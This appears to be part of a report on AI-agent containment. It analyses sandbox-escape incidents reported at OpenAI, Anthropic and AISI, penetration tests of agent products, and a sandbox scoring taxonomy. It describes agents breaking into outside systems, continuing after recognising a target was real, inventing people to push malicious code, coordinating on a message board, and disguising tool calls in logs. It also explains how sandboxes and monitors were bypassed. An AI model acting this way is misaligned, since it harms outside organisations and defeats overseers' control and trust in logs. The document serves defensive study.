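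The repair in early July lasted about two days. OpenAI had closed one flaw but left in place the service that connected the sandboxes to the internet, so the agents only had to find another flaw. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security advisory firm IANS sees significant gaps in monitoring and governance. The dates support this, since people at OpenAI knew about the message board weeks before the managers who handled the July outage did.

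After July 20, OpenAI removed the package service from this environment and required every workload in it to run in a small virtual machine. It is adding two independent layers of network control for high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

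METR's investigation did not cover these changes, so the evidence for them comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's agents have since found another way out. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) reports that OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model in September after an agent contacted an outside chatbot. The agent got out through the system that looks up website addresses, which NVIDIA advises companies to restrict.

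### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. Four of the runs affected the same organisation, so there were three victims.

The agents had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network, in an environment that the testing company Irregular supplied. Anthropic told the agents in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because the two companies had misunderstood each other. The agents therefore had no network boundary to break. Anthropic had also left out the misuse filters and monitoring that it uses in released products, but had kept the models' safety training.

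In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a harmful software package published by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems. The models mostly believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real but continued. An unreleased research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison between models.

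The instructions were a poor substitute for a boundary because they described the network falsely and set no limit on where the agents could search. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. A simple version is to try to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox before each test.

Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber tests that day and identified the incidents the next day. The earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

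According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks. By September, most training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools. Anthropic plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and examine its suppliers' environments more rigorously.

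### AISI's 122 runs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) compares the two cases and points out that AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. AISI wanted to test the agents under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real harm.

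The sandbox held. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. But the environment did not limit what the agents could do to outsiders, and AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Separate virtual machines didn't isolate these runs from one another, because the agents could all read from and write to the same public website.

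AISI found the problem on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and stopped every run within an hour. It now requires a specific reason for granting internet access, and is building finer network limits and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

### How long detection took

| Organisation | Earliest activity | Tests stopped | What led to the discovery |
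|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 26, first unauthorised internet access | July 19–20 | An alert about unusual use of credentials |
| Anthropic | April | July 23 | A review of old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | An alert about unusual outgoing traffic |

None of the three had live monitoring that could stop these tests. Once somebody at AISI understood what was happening, the shutdown took an hour. The employer's emergency stop for the relocation agents would depend just as much on an early alert and someone with the authority to act on it.

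### Why the reports give no failure rate

AISI had 10 bad runs out of 122 (8.2%), while Anthropic had 6 out of 141,006 (about 0.004%). AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, but that doesn't mean AISI's environment was 1,900 times worse.

The totals cover different kinds of runs. Every agent in AISI's test had internet access. Anthropic reviewed runs in which a model might have obtained access, but doesn't say in how many the connection was open. The mix of models also affects the rates. If nine of AISI's 10 runs involved Mythos 5, as its figures imply, the rate for that model was nine in 43, or 21%.

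The runs also influenced each other or shared a cause. Four of Anthropic's six runs repeated the same scenario, some of AISI's agents built on the work of earlier ones, and 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared a single message board. Counting these as independent failures would overstate the evidence. The counts could also be too low, because they leave out any failures the investigators missed.

Even a detailed investigation has gaps. Three people from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI chose the period they could examine. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

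The records may be wrong. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had made some tool calls look different from what ran, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own. On October 6, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence. This supports keeping the log outside the agent's reach, as Airlock does.

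The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Such an investigation would explain one failure better, but calculating a failure rate would still require a count of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.

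### Penetration tests of two agent products

Penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with permission, offer evidence from outside the AI laboratories' own experiments. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM carried out in 2025. The team tested a product that helped developers diagnose and fix software bugs, and another that let customers build and publish their own agents.

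Both products let agents run code with excessive privileges, wide access to files and an open outgoing network connection. In the first, the testers took control of the agent's container and found that it could reach storage holding copies of other projects. In the second, the container held security certificates and details of internal services. Some data also remained there after a session ended, so one customer might have found another's files.

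The developers had relied on three protections that did not work:

- **User approval.** The first team treated a request for help as consent to anything the agent did. But the page that users saw could leave out text that the agent read.
- **Command filters.** The same product allowed only listed commands, but some of those could start others that the developers had meant to forbid.
- **Existing monitoring.** The companies' cloud systems watched for suspicious outsiders. They ignored the agents because the agents' requests came from trusted internal services.

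Two products are too few to show how common these faults are, and the testers worked faster because they had the first product's source code. The companies may have fixed the faults since. But the faults are ordinary, and least privilege would have limited the damage in both cases.

Eykholt and colleagues also examined the February 2026 version of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. It offers sandboxes for its tools, but by default its main session runs outside them, typically with all the user's privileges. An attacker who steers the agent could therefore make it switch off its own protections.

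### What a containment test can show

In SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the University of Oxford and AISI, agents escaped from containers only through known misconfigurations or published flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*.

A test without an escape proves much less. Suppose an employer runs n independent tests and no agent gets out. With 95% confidence, the chance p of an escape in each run could still be as high as the value that satisfies

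(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without an escape, the probability of an escape per run, p, could still be as high as 1%. If the employer then ran 10,000 such agents, it could expect up to 100 escapes.

Even this limit holds only if later runs resemble the tests and the agents don't affect each other. Neither condition held for OpenAI's agents. Those that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely to join the message board, so a test that allowed little reasoning would have underestimated the danger. Once one agent had found a route to the internet, it could share it with the others.

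OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the incident, but the tests missed the flaws in the package service. Anderson had warned in 1972 that a failed attack shows only that one team failed to break in. Test results can also become outdated when an environment gains a new tool or network route, so OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its research environments regularly.

A test is more informative if it separates an agent's willingness to escape from its ability to do so. A well-behaved agent may never try to escape, in which case the test doesn't show whether the sandbox could contain it. The employer could instead give testers full control of the research agent's sandbox and ask them to reach a decoy personnel file. If they fail, the employer has some evidence about the boundary that doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour.

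### Were these bad sandboxes, or is sandboxing not enough?

The chief executive of Coder, a company in this business, argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that the OpenAI escape happened because the sandbox was poorly built, and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. The agents' only permitted exit was a proxy, which could have flaws of its own. He considers this much weaker than a boundary enforced beneath the application.

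He has a commercial interest in better sandboxes, but many of the facts support him. OpenAI's sandboxes shared a service that could reach the internet, and Green notes that the company had not patched a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Anthropic's test had an open connection by mistake, and Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. The two IBM tests found similar neglect.

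OpenAI puts more weight on the models' behavior. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (making models act as their developers intend) as of security. The agents had found several previously unknown flaws, and they found another way out two days after the first repair. A stronger sandbox would also be software, and its designers couldn't patch flaws that nobody had discovered. OpenAI's technical report advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

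The evidence shows that these environments had avoidable weaknesses, but not that a better one would have held, because nobody in these reports tested the same agents in a well-built alternative. The case for better construction is strongest where an agent can work without any connection outside its sandbox. If OpenAI had put all the necessary packages inside each sandbox beforehand, the agents would have had no package service to attack. This would have required more storage and preparation, and some tasks would have failed because they needed a package nobody had anticipated.

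Even a well-built sandbox cannot be enough for agents that must act on the outside world, so the environment also has to control the actions it permits. AISI's agents, for example, caused trouble from inside a sandbox that worked.

### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

Sandboxes differ so much that buyers need a way to compare them. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026 and still under community review, divides protection into seven layers: isolation of the running code, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and monitoring. Each layer gets one score from 0 to 4 for strength and another from 0 to 3 for how finely an administrator can adjust it.

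The table explains the strength scores as TechRadar describes them, with the research agent's network connection as an example.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | The agent can contact any address |
| 1 | The program can ignore the control | A setting asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | The program can't bypass the control from inside, but an operator can change it | A proxy outside the sandbox refuses forbidden addresses |
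| 3 | The kernel enforces the control and nobody can undo it once it applies | The kernel refuses connections for the rest of the session |
| 4 | The resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox | The sandbox has no network device |

Users can apply fixed rules to the scores. For example, the taxonomy counts a product as addressing data theft only if

min(files, network, credentials) ≥ 2

A product that exposes credentials therefore fails, even if its file protection is excellent. This test is better than a general claim that a product is secure, but meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee security. Coder's chief executive estimates that the network boundary in OpenAI's test deserved a 2, which would meet the threshold for that layer, yet agents still got through the boundary.

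He could score little else from the public information he used. OpenAI's technical report gives some of the missing details, such as the separate container for each run and the shared credential, but a buyer would need these details before an incident. The taxonomy's developers have scored 26 products, nearly all from documentation instead of hands-on tests. They also provide a program that checks a product's claims in a running sandbox.

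The taxonomy allows companies to combine products and take the highest score at each layer. This score is valid only if the stronger control covers every route. A strict network filter adds little if a second product has its own internet connection, as OpenAI's package service did. None of the seven layers deals specifically with channels between agents, so a group could score well even if its agents share a message board.

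Coder's chief executive identifies two other gaps in the taxonomy. It has no score for what happens after containment fails, such as how quickly a company can stop the agents and replace its credentials. It scores whether a log exists and resists tampering, but not how soon a person learns about a problem. Both factors mattered at OpenAI, where the tests continued after responders received an alert on June 27.

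### What official guidance can assure

Official guidance mostly addresses how organisations should manage risk, and a company can adopt it without anyone testing its environment. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, for example, covers governance and doesn't assess the security boundary around a running agent. NIST's ten principles for agent identity are more technical, but they cover only identity and access. Six government agencies have also issued joint guidance on agentic AI.

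AISI's own sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the particular test. AISI says it was already using detailed network controls in all its other evaluations when the July incident occurred, but the test involved was an exception. AISI also recommends that organisations that might become targets take ordinary security measures, such as being cautious about code from strangers. Such caution stopped the malicious code in AISI's own incident.

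| Source of assurance | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's risk framework | Whether a company has a process for managing AI risk | Whether a particular sandbox holds |
| NIST's identity principles | What an identity system should achieve | Whether available products achieve it |
| AISI's sandboxing guidelines | How to match a sandbox to a test | Whether staff applied them this time |
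| Agent Sandbox Taxonomy | How products compare at each layer | Whether the documentation is accurate and the layers work together |
| Penetration test | That specific flaws exist in one deployment | Whether other flaws remain |
| Incident investigation | How one environment failed | How often similar environments fail |

An employer choosing an environment for its relocation agents could use all of these, but should give most weight to tests of its own configuration. If someone had left the records agent's network connection open, the employer would not learn this from the product's high score or the supplier's compliance with guidance.
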